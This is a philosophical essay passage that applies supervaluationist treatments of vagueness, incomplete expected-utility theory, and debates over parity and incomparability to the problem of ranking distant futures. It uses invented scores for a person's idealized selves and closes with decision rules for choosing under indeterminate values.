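A simpler theory would add "indefinite" as a third value and work out a sentence's value from the values of its parts. Fine's objection uses a blob that is borderline between pink and red and also borderline small. "The blob is pink", "the blob is red" and "the blob is small" are all indefinite. "The blob is pink and small" is indefinite too, but "the blob is pink and red" is false, because the two colours exclude each other. Both sentences join two indefinite parts, so no table of values can give the right answer for both. Supervaluation can, because every admissible line between pink and red puts the blob on only one side.

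Supervaluation also preserves ordinary logic. "Herbert is bald or he isn't" is true because it holds on every admissible way of drawing the line between bald and not bald, even though neither half is true by itself. In Fine's phrase, the truth "shifts from disjunct to disjunct" as the line moves.

Fine later proposed a different theory of vagueness, which treats a range of cases together instead of one at a time. But supervaluation can be a good way to handle conflicting standards even if it is the wrong theory of words like "bald". It requires only that several standards are admissible and that nothing singles out one of them.

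*Improvisational Agency* (Bagley 2013) uses the same idea to explain how a person's values can be indeterminate. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in occupied Paris who had to choose between staying with his mother, who needed him, and leaving to join the Free French. Bagley suggests that the student had until then faced only easy questions, such as whether to buy his mother a hat or go to a protest, so his values had never needed to be detailed enough to settle a harder one. Several precise versions of his values would fit everything he had felt and done, but some imply that he should stay and others that he should leave. Most people's values are probably even less precise about remote civilizations, since nobody has ever had to choose between two of them.

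We can treat "what she would prefer on reflection" as a vague phrase, and each admissible idealization as one way of making it precise. "Future X is better than future Y" is true, relative to her, if X is better on every admissible idealization. It is false if X is better on none of them, and indeterminate if X is better on only some. We call X *determinately better* when the statement is true.

### Five invented futures

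Suppose Ines has exactly three admissible idealizations. After the first, she judges futures only by how happy their inhabitants are. After the second, she values several goods, including happiness, friendship, knowledge and freedom. After the third, she cares most about continuity, meaning that descendants carry on what people value today. The scores below are invented. Each column has its own scale, with extinction at 0, so a score of 40 in one column needn't represent the same amount of value as 40 in another.

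| Future | Happiness | Plural goods | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded: descendants keep roughly present values | 40 | 70 | 90 |
| Guarded, slightly improved | 45 | 75 | 95 |
| Happy but alien drift | 90 | 60 | 20 |
| Drift to unconscious industry | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Drift to mass misery | −80 | −70 | −40 |

Eight of the ten comparisons are settled. The improved guarded future is determinately better than the original because it scores higher in every column. The two guarded futures and the happy drift are all determinately better than unconscious industry, which is determinately better than mass misery. Ines can reach these verdicts without deciding which of her idealized selves has authority.

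The two remaining comparisons are between the happy drift and each guarded future. The Happiness self prefers the happy drift, by 90 to 40 or 45, while the other two selves prefer both guarded futures to it. Improving the guarded future a little doesn't settle the comparison, although it would if the two futures had been equally good. Some philosophers take this pattern as a sign of parity, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

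It is settled, however, that either the original guarded future or the happy drift is better than the other. This is true in every column because no self gives them equal scores, but the happy drift is better in the first column and the guarded future is better in the others. "Herbert is bald or he isn't" follows the same pattern. Someone who heard that one of the two futures was better might try to find out which, but there is no fact about which one it is.

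Some conditional verdicts are also settled. If the happy drift is better than the guarded future, it is also better than the improved version, because the only self who accepts the first claim also accepts the second. But it is not true that if the happy drift is better, it is *determinately* better. The Happiness self ranks it higher, but the other selves disagree, so the ranking isn't settled. Ines can suppose that the happy drift is better without supposing that all her selves agree.

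Supervaluation also helps with gradual change. According to an ancient puzzle, a man with no hairs is bald, and one more hair never stops a bald man from being bald, so a man with a million hairs is bald. Fine replies that the second premise is false. On any admissible line between bald and not bald, some single hair makes the difference, but which hair depends on the line. Suppose that the guarded future turns into mass misery in a hundred equal steps. The Happiness self would prefer extinction from step 34 onwards, the Plural goods self from step 51 and the Continuity self from step 70. It is settled that extinction becomes preferable at some step, but not at which one. So we can't conclude that a series of small changes is harmless just because nobody can point to the harmful step.

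### Agreement without a shared ideal

Determinate betterness produces a *partial ordering*. If every self ranks X above Y and Y above Z, then every self ranks X above Z, but some pairs may remain unranked. The economist Amartya Sen has long defended such orderings. In his Nobel lecture, Sen (1999) observed that comparisons of how well off people are may be only partial, "often based on the intersection of different points of view", meaning the rankings that all those points of view share.

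An ordering with gaps can still support important decisions. *Reason and Justice* (Sen, 2016) gives the example of Adam Smith and Mary Wollstonecraft, who both opposed slavery. Smith would probably have wanted a larger role for markets after abolition than Wollstonecraft, but they could agree that abolition would be an improvement without agreeing about the perfect society. Likewise, Ines's selves can agree that unconscious industry is worse than the happy drift even though each would design a different ideal future.

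A gap in the ordering can remain however long someone thinks. In Sen's example, Ashraf can stop terrorists from destroying the ancient city of Nineveh, which would kill nobody, or from killing a thousand people elsewhere, but he can't do both. After all the reasoning he can do, he may be unable to rank these outcomes and still be sure that either is better than the destruction of all of Iraq. Sen calls incompleteness *assertive* if it survives all the reasoning available and *tentative* if more information or thought might remove it. The gap between the happy drift and the guarded future is assertive, because the table already gives every relevant score. Many real gaps will be tentative, since nobody knows what people would conclude after ideal reflection. With supervaluation, Ines doesn't have to choose among her idealized selves, but she still has to find out what they would prefer.

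### Gambles and sets of utility functions

People today can only make some of the five futures more likely than others, so a useful ordering also has to cover gambles. In the standard theory, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, a person's preferences among gambles correspond to a single *utility function*, u, which assigns a number to each outcome. She prefers whichever gamble has the higher expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by the outcomes' probabilities. The theory assumes that her preferences are *complete*, meaning that for any two gambles, she either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Von Neumann and Morgenstern admitted that this assumption was doubtful and said that dropping it would lead to a "many-dimensional vector concept of utility", but they didn't develop the idea.

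Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, proved a version of the theorem that permits gaps. It replaces the single function with a set of them, U:

X is weakly preferred to Y if and only if expected u(X) ≥ expected u(Y) for every u in U.

"Weakly preferred" means "considered at least as good". The theorem assumes that the preferences are transitive and meet two further conditions. *Independence* requires that if X is at least as good as Y, then a gamble that gives X with some probability and Z otherwise is at least as good as one that gives Y with the same probability and Z otherwise. *Continuity* requires that if two sequences of gambles each approach a limit, and every gamble in the first is at least as good as its counterpart in the second, then the first limit is at least as good as the second. The theorem also assumes a technical condition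 on the set of outcomes, which any finite list of futures meets.

By the theorem, if each of Ines's selves ranks gambles by expected utility, their unanimous verdicts satisfy transitivity, independence and continuity. This holds even when the selves disagree about some gambles, which leaves the resulting preferences incomplete. Conversely, if a person's preferences satisfy these conditions, they match the unanimous verdicts of some such panel, even if she has never thought of herself as having several idealized selves.

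Adding risk can settle a comparison. The choice between the guarded future and the happy drift is unsettled, but if trying for the happy drift brings a 30 per cent chance of mass misery, the gamble's expected score is 39 for Happiness (0.7 × 90 − 0.3 × 80), 21 for Plural goods and 2 for Continuity. The guarded future scores 40, 70 and 90, so it is determinately better than the gamble. If the chance of misery falls to 29 per cent, the gamble's Happiness score rises to 40.7 and the comparison becomes unsettled again.

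Determinate betterness is slightly stricter than the theorem's ordering. Suppose an improvement raised the guarded future's scores to 45, 75 and 90. All three selves would consider the new version at least as good as the old one, but the Continuity self would be indifferent. By the usual definition in economics, the panel strictly prefers the new version, because it is at least as good as the old one and the reverse isn't true. But it isn't determinately better, because the Continuity self doesn't rank it higher.

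Different panels can produce the same ordering. Dubra and colleagues show that adding a weighted average of functions already in U doesn't change the ordering. If the Happiness and Continuity selves both rank X above Y, so does any compromise between them, so Ines doesn't have to decide whether such compromises are admissible.

She could also replace the whole panel with a single function, such as the sum of the columns. The totals are 200 for the guarded future, 215 for the improved version, 170 for the happy drift, 15 for unconscious industry and −190 for mass misery. These totals respect all eight settled verdicts, but they also rank the guarded future above the happy drift, a comparison that was never settled. Since each column has its own scale, Ines could equally double the Happiness scores, and the happy drift would then beat the guarded future by 260 to 240. Dubra and colleagues prove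 that a single function respecting every strict preference always exists under their conditions, but nobody could tell from it which comparisons had been open.

### Who decides what is admissible

Fine officially leaves admissibility undefined. This is a minor problem for "bald", because competent speakers broadly agree about which ways of using the word would distort its meaning. It is more serious for values, because people's attitudes about how to reflect are often too conflicted to show which idealizations they rule out.

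Supervaluation makes the problem easier in one respect, because Ines only has to exclude the bad procedures, not identify the best one. She can be generous about which ones she admits, since adding an idealization may unsettle a verdict but can never settle an open comparison or reverse a settled one. The danger is in excluding too many. If Ines dismissed her Happiness self, the guarded future would become determinately better than the happy drift. Someone determined to preserve present values could get that verdict simply by finding fault with every procedure that leads people to care mainly about happiness.

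But if we are generous about which selves to admit, one eccentric self can unsettle almost every verdict. Suppose one route of reflection would leave Ines caring only about how much matter her descendants put to industrial use. This Growth self scores the five futures, in the order of the table, at 30, 31, 40, 100 and 60. If she is admissible, only two of the eight settled verdicts survive: the improved guarded future is better than the original, and unconscious industry is better than mass misery. It is no longer settled that mass misery is worse than the guarded future, although the other three selves consider it far worse.

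Ines could look for a flaw in how the Growth self came about. That self may have misunderstood what the industry would produce, or her change of values may have depended on a drug Ines would never have agreed to take. Either would be a good reason to exclude the Growth self. But a procedure with no such flaw might still produce her, just as the egoist novel changed its readers without misleading them.

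Ines could also exclude the Growth self because of what that self concludes. A hair-count cutoff for "bald" that left out Brynner would be inadmissible, however carefully chosen, because he is one of the clear cases that fix what the word means. Perhaps the badness of mass misery is a clear case too, so no one who ranked misery above the guarded future could count as an idealization of *Ines's* values.

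This parallel may well describe how most people think about their firmest convictions, but people idealize their values partly because even firm convictions can be wrong. A Roman might have treated the acceptability of slavery as a clear case and excluded every idealized self who came to oppose it. Ines also could not justifiably say that reflection supports her verdict about misery, because she would have accepted only the kinds of reflection that support it.

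If neither kind of exclusion works, a subjectivist has to accept that the verdict is unsettled. This is less arbitrary than it sounds, because the Growth self has a veto only if Ines could really become her without making a mistake or violating anything she cares about, and perhaps few people could. An eccentric self doesn't always unsettle a verdict either. One who loved industry but hated misery more would still agree with the verdict about misery. It is partly an empirical question how many verdicts would stay settled if a wide range of unusual idealizations proved admissible.

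"Admissible" is probably vague too. Fine discusses borderline cases of borderline cases, such as Herbert's friend James. James has slightly fewer hairs than Herbert, so it may be unclear whether he is clearly bald or a borderline case. Similarly, it may be unclear whether the drug that produced the Growth self really went against Ines's wishes. If the Growth self is a borderline case of an admissible idealization, the verdict about misery is settled on one way of drawing up the panel and unsettled on another, so it is indeterminate whether the verdict is settled.

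Ines could apply supervaluation again, counting a verdict as definitely settled only if it was settled on every admissible way of drawing up the panel. But "admissible way of drawing up the panel" may also be vague, and Fine sees no natural place for the series to stop, though he notes that we have no intuitions beyond the second or third stage. He also says the series can be avoided by treating anything that looks at all like a borderline case as a clear borderline case. For Ines, this would mean admitting every doubtful self, which would make the surviving verdicts secure but leave only two of them.

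### Counting how many idealizations agree

If the panel had a hundred members and only the Growth self denied that mass misery was worse than the guarded future, it would seem perverse to treat the question as no more settled than if the panel had split evenly. Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, distinguish the two cases by measuring how close A comes to being better than B as the share of permissible preference orderings that rank A above B. If the share is close to 1 but below it, A is *almost better* than B. For example, it is hard to say whether Einstein or Bach was the greater genius, easier to favour Einstein over Chopin, and easier still to favour him over Schumann, while he was simply a greater genius than Salieri.

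Hájek and Rabinowicz think that if permissible orderings disagree about A and B, neither is better than the other. But they point out that a supervaluationist could use the same measure for a claim's *degree of determinacy*. On the original panel of three, "the guarded future is better than the happy drift" is determinate to degree two-thirds. There is no hidden fact about which self is right, so this isn't the probability that the claim is true.

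Graded agreement can go badly wrong over a series of changes, because "almost better" is not transitive. Suppose that three selves rank four futures, numbered 1 to 4, as follows:

| Self | Ranking, from best to worst |
|---|---|
| First | 3, 2, 1, 4 |
| Second | 2, 1, 4, 3 |
| Third | 1, 4, 3, 2 |

Two of the three selves approve of each move, from future 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, and from 3 to 4, yet all three rank future 4 below future 1. Hájek and Rabinowicz show how to construct longer series with larger majorities. With 101 futures and 100 selves, 99 selves approve of each of the 100 moves, yet all 100 rank the last future below the first.

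In Hájek and Rabinowicz's illustration, successively larger populations listen to Bach, Strauss, Kenny G and a local army band. Every ordering has a point at which music turns into muzak, and no increase in the audience makes up for crossing it, but that point differs between orderings. A civilization's values could drift in the same way. At each step the descendants might gain a great deal and lose one thing, and only the single self who considered it irreplaceable would object. A civilization that let 99 per cent agreement justify each step could end up with a future that every self would have rejected at the start. It could avoid this by also comparing each new future with the original one. Unanimous approval of every step is safe without that precaution, because determinate betterness is transitive.

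Hájek and Rabinowicz developed the measure to answer a puzzle about population. Suppose a population with excellent lives changes in steps, each making lives slightly worse but much more numerous. Each step seems to be an improvement, so the final population, whose lives are barely worth living, seems better than the first. If some of the steps are only almost improvements, the final population can be worse. Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024), in *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*, consider the measure an advance, but argue that using it to avoid the conclusion that the final population is better has a serious drawback, because a similar argument reaches that conclusion from weaker and more plausible assumptions.

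Measuring agreement also requires weights for the idealizations. Even with equal weights, the result depends on how finely someone divides them. If the Happiness self were split into ten versions that differed only in their favorite kind of joy, the share of selves who preferred the guarded future to the happy drift would fall from two-thirds to one-sixth. The same problem arose when Ines counted how often a claim survived different orders of reflection. Requiring unanimity avoids it, because ten selves who rank the futures alike have no more power to block a verdict than one.

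Hájek and Rabinowicz suggest giving more weight to more reasonable orderings. In practice, they would start from the comparisons we already accept and work backwards to weights that fit them. This suits their aim of showing that a set of existing judgments can be consistent. It is less helpful for judging far futures, where we have few firm judgments to start from. If Ines chose weights to fit her belief that the guarded future was almost better than the happy drift, she couldn't use those weights as evidence for it.

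One graded standard would overrule isolated eccentric orderings without the risk of approving a series of steps that ends in disaster. Hájek and Rabinowicz note that "almost better" becomes transitive if it requires the orderings in favour to have a total weight of 1. If there are infinitely many orderings, this still allows exceptions, because the exceptions can have a total weight of zero. Ines could then disregard the Growth self, provided that this self and any others who shared its ranking of misery had a total weight of zero. But Ines would need a reason to give them no weight, and it is unclear what that reason could be if the Growth self came about without any mistake.

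## Futures that cannot be ranked: incomparability, parity and vagueness

However Ines weighs her idealized selves, they will still disagree about whether the guarded future, in which descendants keep roughly present values, is better than the happy but alien drift. A short argument shows that she would be mistaken to conclude that the two are equally good, as people often do when they can't choose.

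If the two futures were equally good, anything better than the guarded future would also be better than the happy drift. The slightly improved guarded future is determinately better than the original but not determinately better than the happy drift, so the original two are not determinately equally good. Philosophers call this the *small-improvement argument*. Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability* (2022), apply it to holidays. A traveller who can't rank a week in Iceland against a week in Seoul still won't be able to if the airline improves the meal on the flight to Reykjavik.

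The argument rules out equality but leaves open how the two futures compare. Philosophers have proposed that they are incomparable, that they stand in a fourth relation called parity, or that it is vague which one is better.

### Incomparability and parity

Joseph Raz held in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that such options are *incomparable*: neither is better, they are not equally good, and there is no more to say about how they compare. For Raz, the mark of incomparability is that one option can improve without becoming better than the other. He also argued that some relationships depend on a refusal to compare. A person who would put a price on time with her husband doesn't have the kind of marriage most people hope for. Someone might likewise refuse to trade friendship among our descendants for any amount of pleasure. But this refusal is weaker evidence of incomparability, because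 she might simply rank friendship higher, which is a comparison.

The philosopher Ruth Chang denied in *Incomparability and Practical Reason* (1997) that bearers of value are ever incomparable, and "The Possibility of Parity" (2002) gave a formal argument. Suppose we make the guarded future worse in small steps, by reducing its people's health, until it is plainly worse than the happy drift and therefore comparable with it. Chang holds that a small change along one dimension can't change whether two very different things are comparable. If so, we can undo the steps one at a time without losing comparability, and the original guarded future must be comparable with the happy drift too. Since neither is better and they aren't equal, they must be related in a fourth way, which Chang calls *parity*. On Chang's account, the difference between two things on a par has a size but doesn't favour either.

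The main question is whether a small change can have such a large effect. In *Heaps and Chains*, Elson (2014) points out that the argument resembles the ancient puzzle about baldness, and argues that Chang's defence against this charge fails. Ines's panel gives Elson some support. Suppose the people of the happy drift become less happy, lowering its Happiness score from 90 one point at a time. At 41 the selves still disagree, but at 39 all three prefer the guarded future. A two-point drop is enough to settle the comparison, so anyone who thinks the futures were incomparable while the selves disagreed will reject Chang's claim about small changes.

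### Vagueness and the collapsing argument

John Broome's "Is Incommensurability Vagueness?" (1997) proposes that "better" is a vague word and that in these cases it is vague whether it applies, so they can be explained without incomparability or a fourth relation. In his chapter of *Value Incommensurability*, Broome compares a reddish orange with a range of colours running from pure red to bluish purple. Colours near the red end are definitely redder than the orange, those near the purple end definitely aren't, and some in between are borderline cases. Versions of the happy drift, from barely tolerable to magnificent, could relate to the guarded future in the same way.

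Nearly everyone accepts that "better" is somewhat vague. The dispute is about whether there is also a *hard zone*, containing versions of the drift that are definitely not better than the guarded future, definitely not worse and definitely not equally good. Elson explains in *What Does Incommensurability Tell Us About Agency?* why the order of "definitely" and "not" matters. A woman can be a borderline case of tallness if she is not definitely tall, but not if she is definitely not tall. Raz's and Chang's views require a hard zone, and Broome's *collapsing argument* is meant to show that there cannot be one if "better" is vague.

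Suppose there is a hard zone. As the drift improves, it eventually leaves the zone and becomes definitely better than the guarded future, and there is presumably no sharp point at which this happens. So some version at the edge has a mixed status: the guarded future is definitely not better than this version, but it is indeterminate whether this version is better than the guarded future. Broome finds that puzzling, because the drift then has a stronger claim to be better than its rival has, and this seems enough to make it better. Broome's *collapsing principle* states the idea generally:

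If Y is definitely not better than X, but X is not definitely not better than Y, then X is definitely better than Y.

The principle implies that every version at the edge is definitely the better option, so the edge can't be vague. If we insist that it is vague, we have to deny that there is a hard zone.

The main reply is that the principle is false. Elson derives a contradiction from it in *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle*. Elson prefers visiting any large country to visiting any country that isn't large, and otherwise doesn't care about size. France is borderline large. Ireland isn't large, so it is definitely not better than France, and France is better than Ireland only if France is large. By the collapsing principle, France is definitely better, so it must be definitely large. But the same reasoning applied to France and China, which is definitely large, implies that France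 is definitely not large. In *Does the Collapsing Principle Rule Out Borderline Cases?*, Gustafsson (2018) denies that the principle rules out borderline cases but still finds the principle implausible.

A simpler counterexample is the change that raised the guarded future's scores to 45, 75 and 90 and left Ines's Continuity self indifferent. Two selves think the new version is better and none thinks it is worse, so the principle implies that it is determinately better, which it isn't.

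Broome now accepts that the principle has exceptions, though he considers Elson's example contrived and thinks the principle may hold in ordinary cases. A weaker principle, which concludes only that X is definitely better than Y *or equally good*, is consistent with both examples and would still exclude a hard zone. But Broome sees no reason to believe it once the original has failed. *Incommensurability and vagueness* (Rabinowicz 2009) shows how to add vagueness to a formal model that already allows incommensurability, so the two are at least formally compatible.

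The vagueness diagnosis doesn't depend on the collapsing argument. Elson argues in *Incommensurability as Vagueness* that vagueness can explain most of what is puzzling about these cases. Since "better" is vague in any case, believers in a further relation need to show what that relation explains that vagueness doesn't. Broome adds that vagueness accounts for gradation. As the happy drift improves, it seems to get closer to beating the guarded future, which makes sense if more and more ways of sharpening "better" favour it. In a hard zone, by contrast, all the versions would seem to have the same standing. Broome's point is weaker than Elson's, because anyone who counts permissible preference orderings, as Hájek and Rabinowicz do, can explain gradation too.

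Chang replies that stipulation can settle a vague question but not a hard comparison. If it is vague whether Jason Statham is bald, we can stipulate that he is, and no question remains. But someone torn between careers in banking and interior design can't find out which is better by stipulating an answer. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, answer that some plainly vague questions are just as substantive as hard comparisons. In a series of gradually improving careers, it is vague where the good ones begin, yet people who disagree about this don't seem to be arguing only about a word. This answer seems right, because questions about value matter to us in a way that questions about baldness rarely do, which could explain why stipulation feels inadequate even where the difficulty is vagueness.

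### Permissible preferences and admissible idealizations

Wlodek Rabinowicz's "Value Relations" (2008) defines parity exactly by analysing value in terms of required and permissible preferences. X is better than Y if preferring X is required. They are equally good if indifference is required. They are on a par if it is permissible to prefer X and also permissible to prefer Y. They are incomparable if preferring either one and being indifferent between them are all impermissible. A person can prefer X, prefer Y, be indifferent or have no ranking, and at least one of these four attitudes must be permissible. There are therefore 2⁴ − 1, or 15, possible combinations of permissible attitudes, and each is a possible value relation between X and Y.

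We can apply the model by collecting all the permissible preference orderings and calling X better than Y when every one of them ranks X higher. This has the same structure as determinate betterness, with permissible orderings in place of admissible idealizations. If the rankings of Ines's three selves were the permissible ones, the guarded future and the happy drift would be on a par. But we would then have to describe the disagreement differently:

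| Claim about the two futures | If incomparable | If on a par | If it is vague which is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| The guarded future is better | False | False | Indeterminate |
| The happy drift is better | False | False | Indeterminate |
| One of them is better than the other | False | False | True |
| They are comparable | False | True | True |

An idealizing subjectivist has reason to choose the last column. If nothing settles which future Ines would prefer on reflection, it would be wrong to say flatly that neither is better relative to her. Rabinowicz's reading also requires a standard for which preferences are permissible, and a subjectivist would have to say where that standard comes from.

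Parity could still arise within a single idealized self. Even after all possible reflection, the Plural goods self might be unable to rank a future rich in friendship against one rich in knowledge, and adding slightly more knowledge to the second might not change that. That self's single column of scores would then be misleading, because it ranks every pair of futures. Ines couldn't remove this gap in the self's ranking by finding out which self had authority.

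Dorr and colleagues raise an objection to Rabinowicz's model. In the model, X is at least as good as Y if everyone is required either to prefer X or to be indifferent. The new version of the guarded future, with its scores raised to 45, 75 and 90, meets this condition when compared with the old version, and the old version is not at least as good as the new one. Ordinarily, this would mean that the new version is better, but the model implies that it isn't, because indifference is permissible. The vagueness reading avoids this result, since the usual connection between "better" and "at least as good" holds within each self's ranking. Rabinowicz seems willing to accept the consequence, but it counts against his model.

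### The case that everything is comparable

Dorr and colleagues go further and argue that whenever two things can be assessed for goodness, one is at least as good as the other. Part of their evidence is that when people are told Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, they infer that Kyle's is better. This inference would be invalid if the papers could be incomparable, yet it seems valid even when an invented adjective replaces "good".

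Another of their arguments relies on the principle that anything good is better than anything that isn't good. If a series of guarded futures improves in tiny steps from one that isn't good to one that is, then at some point a future that isn't good, G1, is followed by a good one, G2. Believers in incomparability would expect some drifted future to be incomparable with both, since G1 and G2 hardly differ. But a good drifted future would be better than G1, and one that isn't good would be worse than G2, so no drifted future can be incomparable with both. The same reasoning applies where futures become very good or extremely good. With so many exceptions, it is hard to see why incomparability should occur anywhere else.

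*In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson 2024) rejects the arguments that start from this principle. The principle looks doubtful if a future counts as good only when it scores at least 50 for both happiness and freedom. A future that scores 50 for each is then good, and one that scores 95 for happiness and 45 for freedom isn't, but it is far from obvious that the first is better. Dorr and colleagues could reply that "good" doesn't ordinarily work this way. They hold that the logic of comparison doesn't apply to phrases that do, such as "more edifying and entertaining".

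If they are right, either the guarded future is better than the happy drift, or the drift is better, or the two are equally good. This would change less for Ines than it seems, because Dorr and colleagues think it is often vague which of these holds. When people say that neither of two things is better, they usually mean that neither is *definitely* better, just as someone might say that a man with thinning hair is neither bald nor not bald. So comparability is compatible with everything in the last column of the table.

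It would, however, rule out parity within a single self. In *Consequences of comparability* (2021), Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl argue that everyone has complete preferences, because to prefer one thing to another is to like it more, and liking comes in degrees. They note that Irish speakers say tea is "better with me" to mean "I prefer tea to coffee". Each of Ines's selves would then prefer one future in every pair or be indifferent between the two, and the only gaps would come from disagreements between selves or from vagueness about how much one self likes something. They also conclude that there is almost always one thing we ought to do. On the vagueness view, this could hold for the choice between the guarded future and the drift even though nothing settles which we ought to choose.

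### Futures with different people in them

Distant futures are also hard to rank because they differ in who exists and how many people exist. Many people think that adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse. As the philosopher Jan Narveson put it, we are in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. Few people think this about adding someone whose life is agony, and some think that an extraordinarily good life makes the world better. The view is therefore most plausible for lives within a certain range of wellbeing, called the *neutral range*.

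Broome examined this view in *Weighing Lives* (2004). Being neutral can't mean leaving the world as good as before. Suppose the range includes levels 4 to 6. If adding Beth at level 5 left the world equally good, and adding her at level 6 did too, then it wouldn't matter which level she had. But it is clearly better for her to live at 6. This is the small-improvement argument again, and it implies that the worlds with and without Beth are incommensurable, or that it is vague which is better.

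Broome objects that neutrality of this kind is *greedy*, because it can cancel definite losses. Suppose Adam is alone in the world at level 10, and adding Beth at level 5 would make the world neither better nor worse. If only the total matters when the people are the same, a world with Adam at 10 and Beth at 5 is as good as one with Adam at 9 and Beth at 6. So the world with Adam at 9 and Beth at 6 is not worse than the world with Adam alone at 10, even though Adam has lost something and the only other change, adding Beth, was supposed to be neutral. Neutrality can cancel gains in the same way. A world with Adam at 11 and Beth at 4 is no better than one with Adam alone at 10.

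The effect grows with the number of people. One way to model the neutral range is to let each life add its wellbeing minus a critical level, c, and to call one future better than another only if it scores higher for every c in the range. A future with N people at an average level w then scores N(w − c). If the range runs from 10 to 30, the contribution of a trillion extra people varies by 20 trillion units depending on c. That variation can leave two futures unranked even if the one with the extra people also contains an enormous loss elsewhere.

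Suppose a guarded future has 10 billion people at level 50, and a drifted one has 40 billion at level 25. In billions of units, the drifted future is better by 600 to 400 if the critical level c is 10, and the guarded future is better by 200 to −200 if c is 30, so the comparison is unsettled. Now suppose the drift is worse and the 40 billion people live at level 21. Their total wellbeing is 160 billion units lower, but the drifted future is still better by 440 to 400 if c is 10, so the comparison remains unsettled. The guarded future becomes determinately better only if their level falls below 20.

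Because of greedy neutrality, even a future that contains a great deal of misery may not be determinately worse than extinction. A future with only five billion people, all at level −60, would be determinately worse. Adding 40 billion people at level 25 gives the future a score of 250 when c is 10 and −650 when c is 30, so it is no longer determinately worse than extinction. A believer in neutrality can hardly say that the happy people make up for the misery, since adding them was supposed to be neither good nor bad.

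Rabinowicz defends the neutral range by denying that adding a life within it is like adding zero value. If a world with Beth is incommensurable with a world without her, her existence does make a difference to value, and we shouldn't expect it to leave other gains and losses unaffected. Neutrality then no longer seems contradictory, but we also can't ignore added lives when we judge a policy, which is usually what people who find neutrality attractive hope to do.

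Broome himself gives up neutrality and proposes a single critical level that is vague. The calculations stay the same, but the claim that the damaged drift is worse than the guarded future becomes indeterminate instead of false. This fits Ines's case well, because her selves may disagree about the critical level, and the range is then the spread of their opinions. If reflection led them all to a level of 12, the original drift would win by 520 to 380, and if it led them all to 20, the guarded future would win by 300 to 200. They wouldn't need to agree on a level to compare futures with equally large populations, provided it doesn't matter which people exist, because the critical level then cancels out. For example, a future with forty billion people at level 25 is determinately better than one with forty billion other people at level 21.

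## Choosing when the ranking of futures is indeterminate

Ines may have to act long before anyone can rank the futures. Suppose she sits on a council deciding what a new settlement's schools will teach. One curriculum would lead to the guarded future and another to the happy but alien drift, and her idealized selves disagree about which is better. The council can't stay neutral by doing nothing, because the children will grow up with some values either way.

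### Three rules for choosing

*Maximality* permits any option that isn't determinately worse than another available one. Ines may pick either curriculum, because each leads to a future that at least one of her selves prefers. She may not pick an option that leads to unconscious industry, because all of her selves prefer the guarded future.

A stricter rule permits only options that are best on some admissible idealization. Williams calls it *Caprice* in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* (2014), taking the name from Brian Weatherson, and Isaac Levi defended a version of it in *Hard Choices* (1986). With only two options, it permits exactly what maximality permits, but with three the rules can differ. The guarded future scores 40 for Happiness, 70 for Plural goods and 90 for Continuity, and the happy drift scores 90, 60 and 20. Suppose another curriculum would lead to a blended future that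 scores 75, 68 and 70. Maximality permits the blend because it isn't determinately worse than either alternative, but Caprice forbids it because the Happiness self ranks the drift first and the other two rank the guarded future first.

Caprice would permit the blend if Ines also had a self who gave equal weight to all three scores, since the blend's total is 213, against 200 and 170. She could ignore such compromise selves when she was only comparing futures, because they never change a verdict the others agree on, but under Caprice they affect what she may do. Levi counted every weighted average of admissible standards as admissible too. Williams thinks adding such averages would be ad hoc where the rival standards come from indeterminacy. That seems right about idealized values, since there may be no way for Ines to reach the compromise by reflection.

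Under *maximin*, Ines chooses the option whose worst score is highest. Of the two original futures, that is the guarded one, whose worst score is 40, compared with 20 for the drift. But each column has its own scale. Tripling every Continuity score wouldn't change what that self prefers, yet it would raise the drift's worst score to 60 and leave the guarded future's at 40, so Ines would choose the drift instead. She can't use maximin until she has a reason to count a point in one column as equal to a point in another.

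The more familiar form of maximin compares actions by their worst possible outcomes. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, object that the worst possible outcome is often the same whatever one does, so this version permits everything. For example, any curriculum might conceivably end in mass misery. Comparing each self's expected score avoids this problem but requires a common scale. Levi used a worst-case test only to choose among options that had already passed the stricter rule. Used this way, the test would have less to decide, but it would still need a common scale.

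### Williams on acting when the facts run out

Williams's main example is a machine called the Cabinet, borrowed from the philosopher Peter van Inwagen. A man named Alpha goes in and a man named Omega comes out, so altered that it is indeterminate whether he is Alpha. Alpha cares only about himself. Before he goes in, a broker offers to pay Omega thousands of dollars if Alpha gives up a hundred dollars now. Alpha would otherwise spend the hundred on a last party. If Alpha is Omega, investing is worth 100 to him and refusing is worth 10. If he isn't, investing is worth −100 and refusing is worth −90.

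If the machine instead gave Alpha an even chance of survival, he could average these figures to get 0 for investing and −40 for refusing, so he should invest. But when it is indeterminate whether he survives, he has no probability of survival to use as a weight. Williams explores the view that Alpha may then either invest or refuse, aiming to show what a coherent version of this view would involve rather than to prove it. Ines's case differs because her values are unsettled rather than her survival, but Williams (2016), in *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, argues that choice under conflicting values is itself a case of choice under indeterminacy.

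On this model, raising the stakes for one self never obliges Ines to follow it. If the drift's Happiness score rose from 90 to 9,000, she could still choose the guarded future, because two of her selves would still prefer it. Someone who simply didn't know her own idealized values, and could measure them on a common scale, might well find such an increase decisive.

The model also forbids hedging. Suppose it is indeterminate whether a patient is alive or dead, and a doctor can offer an excellent but expensive treatment, a mediocre cheap one, or none. If the doctor were simply uncertain, the cheap treatment might be a sensible compromise. But on one way of settling the matter, the patient is alive and should have the excellent treatment, and on the other, he is dead and should have none. Caprice rules out the cheap treatment because it is not the best option on either way of settling the matter.

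Ines's blended future is in the same position as the cheap treatment, and here the ban on hedging is hard to accept. All three selves think the blend is better than an even chance of the other two futures, which would score only 65, 65 and 55. Each self rejects the blend only because it prefers another available future, but there is no future that all three prefer to the blend. Maximality seems the better guide for choices like this, since it forbids an option only when every self prefers the same alternative.

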